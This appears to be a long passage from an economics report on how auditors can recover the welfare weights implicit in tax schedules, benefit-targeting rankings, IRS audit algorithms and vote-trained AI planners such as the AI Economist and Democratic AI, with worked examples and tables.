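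Bourguignon and Spadaro ran into this problem with French data on single workers. At an elasticity of 0.5, the average weight turned negative for people above roughly the 92nd percentile of wages, but at 0.1 it stayed positive. They concluded that the French authorities either gave the richest taxpayers no positive weight or believed that people respond little to taxes. When they didn't count health insurance contributions as a tax, the average weight stayed positive at both elasticities, except perhaps at the very top, where the estimates were unreliable.

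### Income effects and decisions about whether to work

The formula assumes that people's effort depends only on how much of an extra dollar they keep and not on how well off they are. It also ignores decisions about whether to work at all. Hendren gives a version without these restrictions, building on earlier work by Bas Jacobs and colleagues. In simpler notation, it is

g(z) = 1 − e × T′/(1 − T′) × k(z) − p × [T(z) + B]/[z − T(z)] + r × T′

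The new terms are:

- p, the percentage by which the number of people working at income z rises when their take-home pay rises by 1%
- T(z), the total tax on income z
- B, the benefits a person receives when not working
- r, the amount by which people reduce their earnings when they receive an extra dollar regardless of how much they work

The elasticity e now leaves out the effect of being richer or poorer, because r covers it.

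Suppose a worker earns $20,000, pays $2,000 in tax and would receive $7,000 in benefits if out of work. Each person who takes such a job improves the government's budget by $9,000, which is half the take-home pay of $18,000. If p is 0.3, the weight at this income falls by 0.15. It falls because a tax cut for low-paid workers draws people into work and so recovers part of its cost. A government that could help these workers this cheaply and chose not to must value their dollars less than the basic formula implies.

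Income effects usually matter less. If people earn 10 cents less for each unearned dollar they receive and the marginal rate is 40%, the weight rises by 0.04. Bastani and Lundberg leave these effects out because most estimates are small. An auditor who includes them has to rescale the weights, which no longer average one automatically because even an equal payment to everyone changes how much people work.

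### The elasticity in the AI Economist's economy

To apply the method to the AI Economist's schedule, an auditor would need an elasticity for its simulated economy. Zheng and colleagues, who needed one for their Saez baseline, report two very different figures. For the first, they trained the four simulated workers under a series of flat taxes and used a regression to measure how total income changed with the share that workers kept, which gave about 0.87. For the second, they put a range of elasticities into Saez's formula, trained workers under each resulting tax schedule, and looked for the elasticity that gave the highest social welfare. It was about 3 for both of the planner's objectives.

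The table shows how much the implied weight depends on the elasticity. If an optimizer had produced the 40% top rate in the example, an elasticity of 0.87 would imply a weight of 0.13 on top earners, which suggests a planner that cares little about the rich. With an elasticity of 3, the weight would be −2 and the 40% rate would be more than twice the revenue-maximizing rate, which suggests a badly inefficient tax.

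Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade between workers, which Saez's formula leaves out. When a higher tax leads the most skilled worker to buy less, the formula doesn't include the suppliers' lost earnings. It can account for this extra harm only through a higher elasticity, so the best-performing value can be far above the measured one. Workers also shift income between tax years, which may add to the gap. They gain nothing from doing so under a flat tax, so a regression on flat taxes can't detect it.

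The value of 3 therefore isn't a measurement of how workers respond, which makes it unsuitable for an audit. It also reflects the very values the auditor is trying to find, because Zheng and colleagues selected it for scoring best on a particular welfare objective.

The figure of 0.87 is a real measurement, but it doesn't rescue the formula. Suppose that in the top-rate example, with an elasticity of 0.5, top earners respond to the higher rate by buying less, and prices fall. This shifts $2,000 from their suppliers to them. Ignoring any tax on this amount, top earners now lose $8,000 instead of $10,000, and their suppliers lose $2,000. If the suppliers' weight is 1.5, the condition for the best rate becomes

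8,000 × g + 2,000 × 1.5 = 5,000

so the weight on top earners is 0.25, not 0.5. If the suppliers' weight is 2, it is 0.125. The auditor can't find one group's weight without knowing the other's.

Bergstrom and Dodds show how to solve for all the weights together. The auditor starts with a guess, uses it to calculate the side effects on other people, updates the guess, and repeats until the weights stop changing. This works if a tax change's direct effects on people's welfare are larger than its indirect ones. In their simulation of the US tax system, the weights varied much less with income when wages could respond to taxes than in the standard calculation. Cutting taxes where the weights are negative may also no longer be enough to make everyone better off, because the side effects could hurt somebody else.

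Each run of the AI Economist has only four workers, so the income distribution has to come from pooling many runs. Zheng and colleagues pooled 16,000 annual incomes to analyze each tax policy. Under the AI planner's taxes, 92% fewer incomes fell in the top bracket than under the baselines, so an estimate of the weight there would rest on relatively few observations.

### Schedules with brackets

The derivation above changes the tax rate in an arbitrarily narrow band of incomes. The AI Economist's planner could set only one rate per bracket, so at best its seven rates yield seven average weights.

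The auditor can find each of these by repeating the top-rate argument for a whole bracket. The formula then replaces a(z) with the total income of the people in the bracket divided by the total income taxed at the bracket's rate. Suppose a rate of 30% applies between $40,000 and $80,000. A hundred people earn within this range, averaging $60,000, and another hundred earn more. The people in the bracket earn $6 million in total. The rate applies to an average of $20,000 for each of them and to $40,000 for each person above, which also comes to $6 million, so the ratio is 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the implied weight is 0.89. This is an average over everyone who earns more than $40,000, with each person counted in proportion to their income taxed at the 30% rate.

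Because the planner sets rates in five-point steps, the best rate could be anywhere between about 37.5% and 42.5% when the planner chooses 40%. In the top-rate example with an elasticity of 0.5, this puts the weight between 0.45 and 0.55, a small range compared with the uncertainty from the elasticity.

The thresholds between brackets are a bigger problem. Where the rate rises, some people choose to earn exactly the threshold amount because they would keep less of the next dollar. Where the rate falls, some people are equally happy with an income below the threshold and another well above it, and a tiny tax change can make them switch from one to the other. The rate in the AI Economist's schedule falls this way at 160 coins. Bastani and Lundberg's formula for the weight at z is valid only inside a bracket. At a threshold in a smooth income distribution, the formula would give an infinite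 weight where the rate rises and an infinitely negative one where it falls.

Bergstrom and Dodds handle these groups separately. People who have stopped at a threshold don't move in response to a small tax change, so taxing them slightly more loses no revenue through changed behaviour. People who are about to jump respond to the total tax at each of their two possible incomes, and each jump changes revenue by the difference between those two taxes. When Bergstrom and Dodds smoothed the US income tax schedule, all the weights came out positive. When they kept the actual brackets and let people stop and jump, the schedule was no longer efficient. So an auditor who smooths a schedule for convenience could reach the opposite conclusion about whether it is efficient. However, people may not respond this precisely to thresholds. In a version where people could choose only from a few incomes, the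 weights were much flatter than in the smooth case.

A tax schedule reveals only the average weight at each income, so many social welfare functions can fit it equally well. Bergstrom and Dodds therefore warn against using the recovered weights to judge large reforms. Sometimes no weights fit, as when people differ in only one respect, such as skill, but the system taxes both income and savings, and the two taxes imply different weights for the same person.

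### If the auditor can run the simulation

An auditor with access to the simulation can measure the cost of a tax cut directly instead of using the formula. Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, did this for Germany. They raised the disposable income of households in each percentile of the income distribution by €100 a year and used a labour supply model to predict how working hours would change. The weight is the total cost to the government divided by what the cost would have been without any change in behaviour, so if a €100 tax cut costs €200 per household, the weight is 2.

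This method allows for people who jump between distant incomes and for couples who decide together how much to work. Other studies have often found that low-paid working households have the lowest weights, sometimes zero or negative. Isaak and Jessen found weights for this group only slightly below those for households in the middle. They explain that in their model a tax cut at a low income can also lead people with much higher incomes to move down to that income, which makes the cut more expensive, while many earlier models rule this out. Some of the apparent disregard for the working poor may therefore come from the models rather than from governments.

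For an AI-designed schedule, the auditor would cut taxes slightly in one income range, retrain the simulated workers until they had adapted, and compare revenue before and after. This would take many runs, because random differences between training runs could easily exceed the effect of a small tax cut. Zheng and colleagues gave up on estimating separate elasticities for different incomes because their estimates varied too much. If prices or wages changed, the auditor would also have to include everyone else's gains and losses, as in the example with the suppliers.

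### Checklist for an audit

- Collect the marginal rate at every income, including benefits that people lose as they earn more. Record which contributions count as taxes.
- Use the distribution of incomes under the schedule in question. For a simulated economy, take it from the simulation, pool enough runs to estimate a(z), and report how many observations lie in the top bracket.
- Choose a low and a high elasticity, and say whether each comes from the simulation or from real data. Don't use one that someone tuned to maximise a welfare score.
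- Find out what people receive when they don't work and how many would start working if taxes fell. Without this, the weights on low-paid workers will probably be too high.
- List the rates the optimizer could change, the size of its steps and any caps. If it set one rate per bracket, report one weight per bracket.
- Say how the calculation treats thresholds, and run it with and without smoothing.
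- Check whether one person's response to a tax changes other people's wages or prices. If so, solve for all the weights together.
- Report the average weight above each income before the weight at each income, along with the elasticity at which it would reach zero. This is (1 − T′)/(a × T′), or 1 in the top-rate example.

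## Recovering the weights from a ranking of who gets help

Many automated policies score and rank people instead of setting tax rates. They offer a cash transfer, a loan or a training place from the top of the list down until the money runs out. Other programs rank people for something unwelcome, such as a tax audit. To recover the weights behind a ranking, an auditor of the program needs to know its treatment effect on each person, meaning the change it causes in that person's outcome.

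### Why the ranking isn't enough

A program that puts poor households first may give their well-being more weight, or it may weight everyone equally and put poor households first because help does more for them. If they gain much more than others, the same ranking could even come from a program that gives them a lower weight.

Suppose a program ranks six households from two groups, and each household costs the same to help. An auditor has estimated how much help would raise each household's well-being. The last column shows this gain multiplied by a weight of 0.8 for group A and 1 for group B.

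| Place | Group | Gain | Weight × gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 12 | 9.6 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | A | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | A | 8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | B | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | B | 3 | 3 |

If the program ranks households by weight times gain, it gives group A less weight than group B, even though three of the first four households it would help come from A. The second-ranked household, from B, gains 9, and the third, from A, gains 10. So 9 times B's weight must be more than 10 times A's, which puts A's weight below 0.9 of B's. The first-ranked household, from A, gains 12, so 12 times A's weight must be more than 9 times B's, which puts A's weight above 0.75 of B's. Group A's households still rank high because they gain more, 10 on average compared with 6, and this outweighs their lower weight.

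The auditor can work this out only because gains vary within each group. If every household in A gained 10 and every household in B gained 6, a ranking with A on top would show only that A's weight was more than 0.6 times B's. With a list of the four winners instead of the full ranking, the auditor could still find the lower limit of 0.75 but not the upper one, because the program turned down nobody in A.

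### Estimating the weights from real data

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this reasoning into a statistical method. Real rankings contain mistakes, so there may be no weights that fit every comparison. The method looks for the weights that make the observed ranking most likely:

1. Estimate how much the program changes each outcome for each household, ideally from a randomized trial. The estimates have to vary with household characteristics.
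2. Write the value of helping household i as Sᵢ = ωᵢ × (β₁Δ₁ᵢ + β₂Δ₂ᵢ + … + α). The Δs are the estimated effects on each outcome, and the βs are the values the policy places on those outcomes. The constant α is the value of giving the benefit regardless of its measured effects, and ωᵢ is the weight on the household, which depends on characteristics such as income.
3. Treat the ranking as a series of choices. At each place, the probability that household i comes next is exp(Sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all the households that don't yet have a place. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole ranking.
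4. Search for the ωs and βs that make this likelihood as large as possible. Björkegren and colleagues set α to 1, which fixes the scale of the βs.
5. Repeat the whole procedure many times with randomly reweighted data. The resulting confidence intervals reflect errors in the estimated effects as well as in the weights.

The method also needs an exclusion restriction, meaning that at least one characteristic must affect how much a household gains without affecting its weight. Otherwise the ωs could explain any ranking with every β at zero. With the restriction, the auditor can compare households that have the same weight but different gains. If those with larger gains tend to rank higher, gains count in the ranking, and the strength of the pattern shows how much. The weights explain any remaining differences between groups.

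If no characteristic clearly qualifies, the auditor can assume part of the answer and estimate the rest. For example, the auditor could assume that the policy values only health, then estimate the weights that would explain the ranking.

The weight ω multiplies a gain in well-being, not a dollar, so it corresponds to the moral part of a welfare weight. The auditor's measure of the gain accounts for the other part, the value of money. Björkegren and colleagues measure consumption in logarithms, so a given percentage increase counts the same for rich and poor before weighting.

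### What Mexico's PROGRESA valued

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and paid poor households about $20 a month on average. Families had to keep up doctor's visits or school attendance, and about 99% did.

Within poor communities, PROGRESA ranked households by a poverty score. Its designers first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person. They then fitted a formula to predict this classification from characteristics such as occupation, housing materials and whether people spoke an indigenous language. Community meetings reviewed the list and changed little. The procedure predicted poverty but did not estimate who would gain most or set how much anyone's welfare counted.

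The government phased the program in at random, starting with 320 villages in 1998 and adding another 186 in 2000, which made it possible to estimate the effects. On average, the transfers raised household consumption by about 16% and reduced sickness among young children by 0.165 days per child, but had no clear effect on missed school days. Indigenous households gained more consumption than others. Björkegren and colleagues estimated the effects from 6,784 households and the weights from the ranking of 7,767. For their exclusion restriction, they assumed that details such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household affected its gains but not its weight.

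The table's results are in logarithms, so 0.10 means roughly 10% more. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The first column describes the ranking without accounting for gains.

| Characteristic | Priority in 1999 ranking | Weight implied by 1999 ranking | Weight implied by 2003 ranking | Residents' stated weight, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 (−0.23 to −0.04) | 0.06 (0.005 to 0.20) | 0.07 (0.06 to 0.07) |
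| Log of income | −0.24 | −0.19 (−0.23 to −0.14) | −0.07 (−0.11 to −0.04) | −0.07 (−0.27 to 0.13) |
| Each extra household member | 0.12 | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) | 0.09 (0.08 to 0.10) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.05) |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 (−0.94 to −0.50) | −0.42 (−0.58 to −0.30) | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.03) |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than others, but their implied weight was about 16% lower. As in the example with groups A and B, their larger gains more than explain their high ranking. In VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the same researchers conclude that someone who accused the program of ethnic favouritism would be overlooking part of the explanation.

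The evidence that indigenous households had a lower weight is weaker than the evidence that their high ranking didn't come from a high weight. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the indigenous weight turned positive, though it was still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. It was also positive when they used only the list of eligible households. Switching to pesos may have raised the weight partly by changing what it measures, since a weight based on pesos also reflects that a peso does more for someone who consumes less.

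The same point applies to income. A household with a quarter of another's income has an implied weight about 1.3 times as high, which by itself suggests mild concern for the poor. If it also consumes a quarter as much, an extra peso of consumption raises its well-being four times as much, so the peso counts about 5.2 times as much overall.

The βs need a different interpretation here because families choose how to spend the cash. If the policy deferred to their choices, all the βs would be zero and only α would remain. Instead, the estimate for log consumption is 6.07 (4.04 to 7.19), which suggests that the policy valued consumption more than the families did. The estimate is −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03) for a missed school day and −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56) for a child's sick day, so the ranking reveals little about how the policy valued health. About 55% of the value of helping an average household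 comes from giving the transfer at all, 45% from consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling.

Björkegren and colleagues use the term "paternalism" for the difference over consumption, and a statistical test strongly rejects the hypothesis that the policy deferred to families. But they warn that if a policy favours needy households and the data measure need poorly, concern for need can appear in the results as a value placed on consumption. This seems a real possibility for PROGRESA, since its designers built the score to predict poverty.

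For the last column of the table, they surveyed 429 Mexican residents about which households should have priority and how much different outcomes matter. Residents gave indigenous households a slightly higher weight, unlike the 1999 ranking but like the government's revised score of 2003. They also valued children's health more than the policy implied, and more than they expected parents to. The sizes of the numbers depend partly on how much random error each ranking contains, so they are hard to compare across columns. The signs and the relative sizes within a column are more informative.

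The method can also derive a ranking from a set of values. With equal weights on all households, the priority for indigenous households would have risen from 0.61 to 1.99, which confirms that the actual ranking placed them lower than their gains alone would have. With the residents' values, it would have been 2.29. A policy based only on schooling gains would have put richer households first and reduced missed school days by 14% compared with the actual program. Under one based only on health gains, indigenous status would have had almost no effect on priority, and sick days would have fallen by 7%.

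### Targeting the poorest or those who gain most

Anyone who builds a targeting algorithm faces this choice of values in advance. Most anti-poverty programs try to find the poorest households, but a planner who wants to raise total well-being also cares about how much each household gains. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) compares the two aims using cash transfers in Kenya.

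The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. In an earlier version of their paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) used machine learning on 4,749 eligible households to predict how poor each would be without the transfer and how much it would gain. They then compared the poorest half with the half that gained most. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person, but the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the half that gained most. Household size was the best predictor of both. The households that gained most had about six members on average, compared with three among the poorest, and were less than half as likely to be headed by a woman.

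The table shows which households a planner would help with enough money for half of them. The planner's welfare function is W = (1 − e^(−αy))/α, where y is consumption per person and a higher α gives more priority to the poor. This α is unrelated to the constant in the ranking method. The second column, calculated from the formula, shows how much more a dollar counts for someone who consumes $100 less a year.

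| α | Relative value of a dollar | Share of the poorest half chosen | Share of the half that gains most chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 2.1 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 4.5 | 96% | 29% |

Only the last two rows come close to targeting the poorest. In the last row, a dollar counts 4.5 times as much for someone who consumes $100 less, and 20 times as much for someone who consumes $200 less. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting on poverty alone isn't attractive here unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". A program that ranks by poverty and ignores gains therefore implies very steep weights, even if its designers only meant to find the poor.

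This doesn't mean that programs should always favour those who gain most. Some households may gain less because they can't get credit or are shut out of markets, and a ranking by gains would penalise them. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that giving cash to those who can use it best could strengthen the case for other programs that remove these barriers for the poorest. Who gains most also depends on the outcome measured. On an index of food security, the poorest gained at least as much as others, though this may be because the index measures food per person, and larger households had to share the same transfer among more people.

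### Selecting people for tax audits

A similar choice arises when the ranking imposes a burden. For *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) worked with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to study how algorithms select taxpayers for audit. They used about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014, which show what an audit would find for people the agency wouldn't normally select. People with the highest incomes were the most likely to have underpaid, and they underpaid by the largest amounts.

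They trained random forests to predict either whether someone had underpaid by more than $200 or how much they had underpaid. They ranked people by each prediction, and also by the predicted amount per dollar of audit cost. Audits are limited to 0.644% of taxpayers under the first two rankings and to a budget of $125 million under the third.

| Ranking by | Who gets audited | Revenue | Audits that find no significant underpayment |
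| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of underpaying | Lower-middle and middle incomes | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| Expected amount | Mostly high incomes | $10.2 billion | 23% |
| Expected amount per dollar of cost | Almost entirely low incomes | $21.1 billion | 35% |

The model that predicted the chance of underpaying selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes for audit. It was the most accurate in that few audits found no underpayment, but it raised less than a third as much revenue as the model that predicted the amount underpaid. Black and colleagues also tried to correct the first model with standard fairness constraints, such as giving people who had underpaid the same chance of an audit at every income level, but this was much less effective than changing what the model predicted. The constraints cut revenue from $3.1 billion to as little as $0.5 billion and still left the highest earners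 with too few audits.

The third row complicates the apparent gains in revenue and fairness from predicting amounts. An audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS mostly conducts by mail. An agency that counts only revenue and its own costs therefore makes better use of a small budget by auditing the poor. The low cost is partly a policy choice, since the IRS treats an unanswered letter as an admission.

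None of these objectives includes what the taxpayer loses. Suppose the government shares out the revenue equally, so that each dollar has a weight of one. With the weights of 1.6 and 0.4 from the first example in this report, recovering a dollar from the poorer person lowers welfare by 0.6, and recovering one from the richer person raises it by 0.6, before counting the time and stress of the audit. It's reasonable to argue that people have no claim to money they owed in tax, or that audits deter others from cheating, but the objective would have to include these considerations explicitly. Black and colleagues acknowledge that theirs isn't a full welfare analysis and that they had no data on the burden to taxpayers.

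### Learning a policy with an inequality-averse objective

In policy learning, an algorithm uses data on past treatments to find a rule that assigns people to a program by their characteristics. The usual objective is the average outcome, but recent work builds concern for inequality into the objective. In *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, Fan, Qi and Xu (2026) use the average outcome among the worst-off share α of the population. An α of 1 gives the ordinary average, and an α close to 0 gives maximin.

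Everyone in the worst-off share α has a weight of 1/α, and everyone else has a weight of zero. With α at 0.25, a dollar counts four times the average for anyone in the bottom quarter and nothing for someone just above it. The policy can also change who is in the bottom quarter.

Fan and colleagues tested this on data from a US job-training experiment. Rules that targeted the bottom 25% or 30% performed fairly well under a range of objectives, but those that targeted the average or the bottom 80% could leave the bottom 25% substantially worse off.

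A designer could also choose this objective for robustness rather than fairness. Fan and colleagues show that it protects against differences between the people a policy will serve and those in the data. The average of the worst-off quarter is also the lowest average that could result if some kinds of people were up to four times as common as in the data. A designer who chose the objective for robustness would therefore also give zero weight to three quarters of the population.

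*Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (Ai, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that works for many other objectives, including reducing the Gini index, raising the average income of the poorer half relative to the overall average, and narrowing the ratio between two points in the income distribution. Differentiating the first two objectives gives the weights in the last two rows below, for a population with a Gini index of 0.4 where the average income of the poorer half is half the overall average.

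| Objective | 10th percentile | 40th percentile | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average income | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average income × (1 − Gini) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Average of the worst-off quarter | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower Gini index | 3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Poorer half's average ÷ overall average | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The last two objectives have negative weights at the top because they measure only relative incomes. An algorithm could raise its score by keeping a better-off person out of a training course that would have helped them, even if nobody else got the place. Under the last objective, a $3 loss in the richer half counts as much as a $1 gain in the poorer half.

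If the objective is to reduce the ratio of the 90th percentile income to the median, the incomes of the poorest people don't count. If it is to reduce the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile, the algorithm can improve its score by making people in the middle poorer. Multiplying average income by one minus the Gini index avoids these problems, since no one's weight falls below zero in a large population.

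## Finding the weights in systems trained on votes or revenue

Some designers train a program to win votes or raise revenue instead of giving it a social welfare function. An auditor can still derive the welfare weights from the training target, as with any other objective.

### How a vote target implies weights

Suppose a program maximises the expected number of people who vote for its policy. Each person's chance of voting yes, p, rises with what they gain from the policy compared with the alternative, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

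p = 1/(1 + e^(−s × gain))

The parameter s sets how sharply votes respond to gains. The slope of the curve is s × p(1−p), so if s is the same for everyone,

weight of person i ∝ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × (how much one more dollar adds to i's gain)

The first factor is 0.25 for someone with a 50% chance of voting yes and 0.09 for someone with a 90% chance. If a dollar adds equally to both people's gains, the undecided voter counts about 2.8 times as much as the likely yes voter. Someone with a 10% chance has the same low weight as someone with a 90% chance, because a dollar is unlikely to change either vote.

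Economists found hidden welfare weights in elections long before anyone trained a program on votes. In *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1987) modelled two parties that promise transfers to groups of voters. Voters care about their own consumption and about other things, such as ideology, which the parties can't observe exactly. Each party tries to maximise its expected lead in votes. In equilibrium, both parties promise the same transfers, which also maximise a weighted sum of everyone's well-being. A voter's weight depends on how likely the voter is to be nearly indifferent between the parties. If the parties' uncertainty about voters' other preferences follows a logistic distribution, the weight is p(1−p), where p is the probability that the voter chooses a given party.

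If the parties are equally uncertain about every voter, the weights are equal and the outcome is utilitarian. Otherwise both parties favour groups with weak party loyalties. If poor voters lean towards one party and rich voters towards the other, middle-income voters can end up with the highest net incomes, although neither party set out to favour them.

These weights exist only because votes are uncertain. As *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) points out, majority voting adds up people's rankings of the options, while a utilitarian adds up how much each person gains. If everyone were certain to vote for the option that was better for them, a person who gains $1 and a person who gains $1,000 would each contribute one vote, and an extra dollar would count only if it changed somebody's vote.

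Whether the target is votes or victories also matters. Battaglini (2014), in *A dynamic theory of electoral competition*, explains that when electoral districts are small, parties ignore those where the result is certain, because an extra vote there would not change who wins. He also shows that when the contested districts change from one election to the next, competition for votes typically leads to inefficient policies, which no set of positive weights could justify.

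### The game behind Democratic AI

The AI company DeepMind developed Democratic AI, the vote-trained program mentioned in the first section. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested it in an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, every player receives coins, puts any number into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution mechanism divides it among the players. One player, called the head, receives 10 coins a round. The other three, called tails, each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the game.

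The researchers compared three standard ways to divide the fund. In the example below, the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail contributes both of its coins, so the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Mechanism | Rule | Head receives | Each tail receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times own contribution | 8 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

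In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under equal shares, since players could live off others' contributions. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but left the head far richer than the tails. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tails learned to contribute more but the head didn't, perhaps because the head puts in 5 coins and gets back only 2.5, as shown in the table.

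Koster and colleagues then trained a planner to find a more popular rule:

1. They collected games from about 4,000 pilot participants and trained neural networks to imitate how these people contributed.
2. They ran a tournament between redistribution rules, with the simulated players as voters. The liberal egalitarian rule won, so it became the planner's opponent.
3. In each of 10,000 updates, simulated players played 512 games under the planner's rule and 512 under the opponent's, then voted. The planner adjusted its rule to raise the expected number of votes.
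4. New human players tried the planner's rule and a rival for ten rounds each, and voted on which to play again for money. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

The planner saw only the current round's endowments and contributions. It had no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule easier to describe.

### What a coin was worth to the planner

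To apply the formula, an auditor has to know how the simulated players voted. Koster and colleagues had noticed in pilot games that people's votes depended most on their payout from the fund relative to their endowment. They therefore divided each simulated player's payouts by that player's endowment, added up the results over ten rounds, and fed the difference between the two mechanisms into a logistic curve with a slope of 1.4. One more coin from the fund adds 1/endowment to this difference, so

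weight of a coin for player i ∝ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / endowmentᵢ

If the head receives 10 coins a round, the tails receive 2 and everyone is at 50%, the weights are 0.25 for the head and 1.25 for each tail, so a coin counts five times as much for a poor player as for the rich one. This priority comes from a pattern in pilot votes, and nobody chose it because they thought it was fair.

The other factor can cancel the tails' priority. A tail who has received four more coins over the whole game than under the rival mechanism has a 94% chance of voting for the planner. The next coin for this tail is worth about as much to the planner as a coin for a head who has a 50% chance of voting for it.

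The voting rule also leaves out the coins that players keep. Suppose a tail player with 4 coins contributes all of them and gets 3 back. The player is one coin worse off than if they had kept all 4 and received nothing, but their payout has risen from 0 to 3, so the simulated vote moves towards the planner. The rule therefore gives a positive weight to coins paid out by the fund and zero weight to coins a player keeps.

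Real voters seem to have behaved somewhat differently. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, reports a regression on the votes from the later experiments. Relative payout was the only variable that predicted votes against every rival. The absolute number of coins also mattered against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, and its statistical signal there was stronger. To the extent that people vote on absolute payouts, the division by endowment drops out and the priority for the tails shrinks. The planner's weights therefore only approximate those implied by the actual votes.

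### What the planner learned and how people voted

The planner's rule mostly followed the liberal egalitarian one, rewarding players for the fraction of their coins that they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs. Koster and colleagues interpret this as a discovery that people like mechanisms that punish free riders. The human votes are consistent with that, but the planner can't have learned this preference from its training target, because the simulated players voted only on their own payouts. The penalty could win their votes only by changing those payouts, most likely by getting players to contribute more.

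In an experiment with 2,508 people, the planner's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. The last result hides large differences. According to the preprint, the planner's rule won 64.5% of votes when everyone had equal endowments, but only 43.5% when the tails had 2 coins each. (The preprint's counts add up to 53.8% overall, slightly below the published figure.)

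Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Among 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the planner to these human referees. The referees responded less to contributions than the planner did, and in particular gave the tails too little when they contributed generously from their small endowments.

The researchers also trained a second planner on "rational" simulated players, which adjusted their contributions each round to increase their own return instead of imitating people. This planner paid out mainly to the tails. When real people played under it, the head soon stopped contributing and the fund shrank for everyone. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the original planner, though the two did about equally well when endowments were equal.

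Both kinds of simulated players voted by the same rule. An auditor who saw only the two policies might conclude that the second planner's designers cared less about the rich player, when they had changed only the prediction of how players would respond. The inverse-optimum method has the same weakness when the auditor assumes the wrong elasticity.

### Majorities and minorities

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training a system to win votes can favour the many at the expense of the few, which they call the "tyranny of the majority". They consider this less of a problem in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, similar to those in law. In the preprint, they add that there are no straightforward solutions.

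An auditor who looks only at the weights could miss this problem. Suppose four voters with equal endowments each have a 50% chance of voting yes. Their weights are equal, so moving one coin between them barely changes the expected number of votes. But suppose the program takes a larger amount from one voter and splits it among the other three, so that s × gain is −3 for the loser and 1 for each winner. The loser's chance of voting yes falls to 5%, each winner's rises to 73%, and the expected number of votes rises from 2 to 2.24. A utilitarian function would score this transfer as a loss if each extra coin did less good than the last. After the transfer, a coin counts more than four times as much for each winner as for the loser, so the program is unlikely to reverse it. The auditor of a vote-trained system should therefore calculate the weights and also test some large transfers.

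Others have questioned whether the method deserves its name. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Saetra et al., 2022) describes it as essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the system's designers, concedes that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representatives. It also warns that people might try to manipulate a mechanism if they know their behaviour will train it. These criticisms seem fair, but they apply more to how people might use the system than to the experiment itself, which its designers present as a way to develop policies rather than to govern.

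### Later experiments

The choice of rival affects the weights because it changes how likely each person is to vote yes. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to choose one. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the method starts with a random mechanism, has people vote between two games played under it, trains a better mechanism on those votes, and repeats. After about seven cycles, the resulting mechanism was more popular than strong rivals designed by people. Since voters always compare two versions of the same mechanism, most should have a fairly close to 50% chance of voting for either one. The p(1−p) factors would then be nearly equal, and the weights would depend mainly on how much a coin affects each person's vote.

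In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximise the total coins players kept rather than to win votes, so every coin had the same weight. In their game, a planner gives four players resources from a common pool, and whatever they return grows by 40%. Players kept about 150% more coins in total under the trained planner than under the best standard rule, which gave players resources in proportion to what they had returned. The outcome was also more equal, with a Gini index just above 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The objective did not include equality, but permanently excluding players would have left fewer people to replenish the pool.

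The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner by sharing resources more equally when the pool was nearly full. A retrained planner earned slightly more coins than this rule, but with more inequality. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, so the higher-earning policy would have lost a vote. Some of this preference may be due to the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the planner's general aim.

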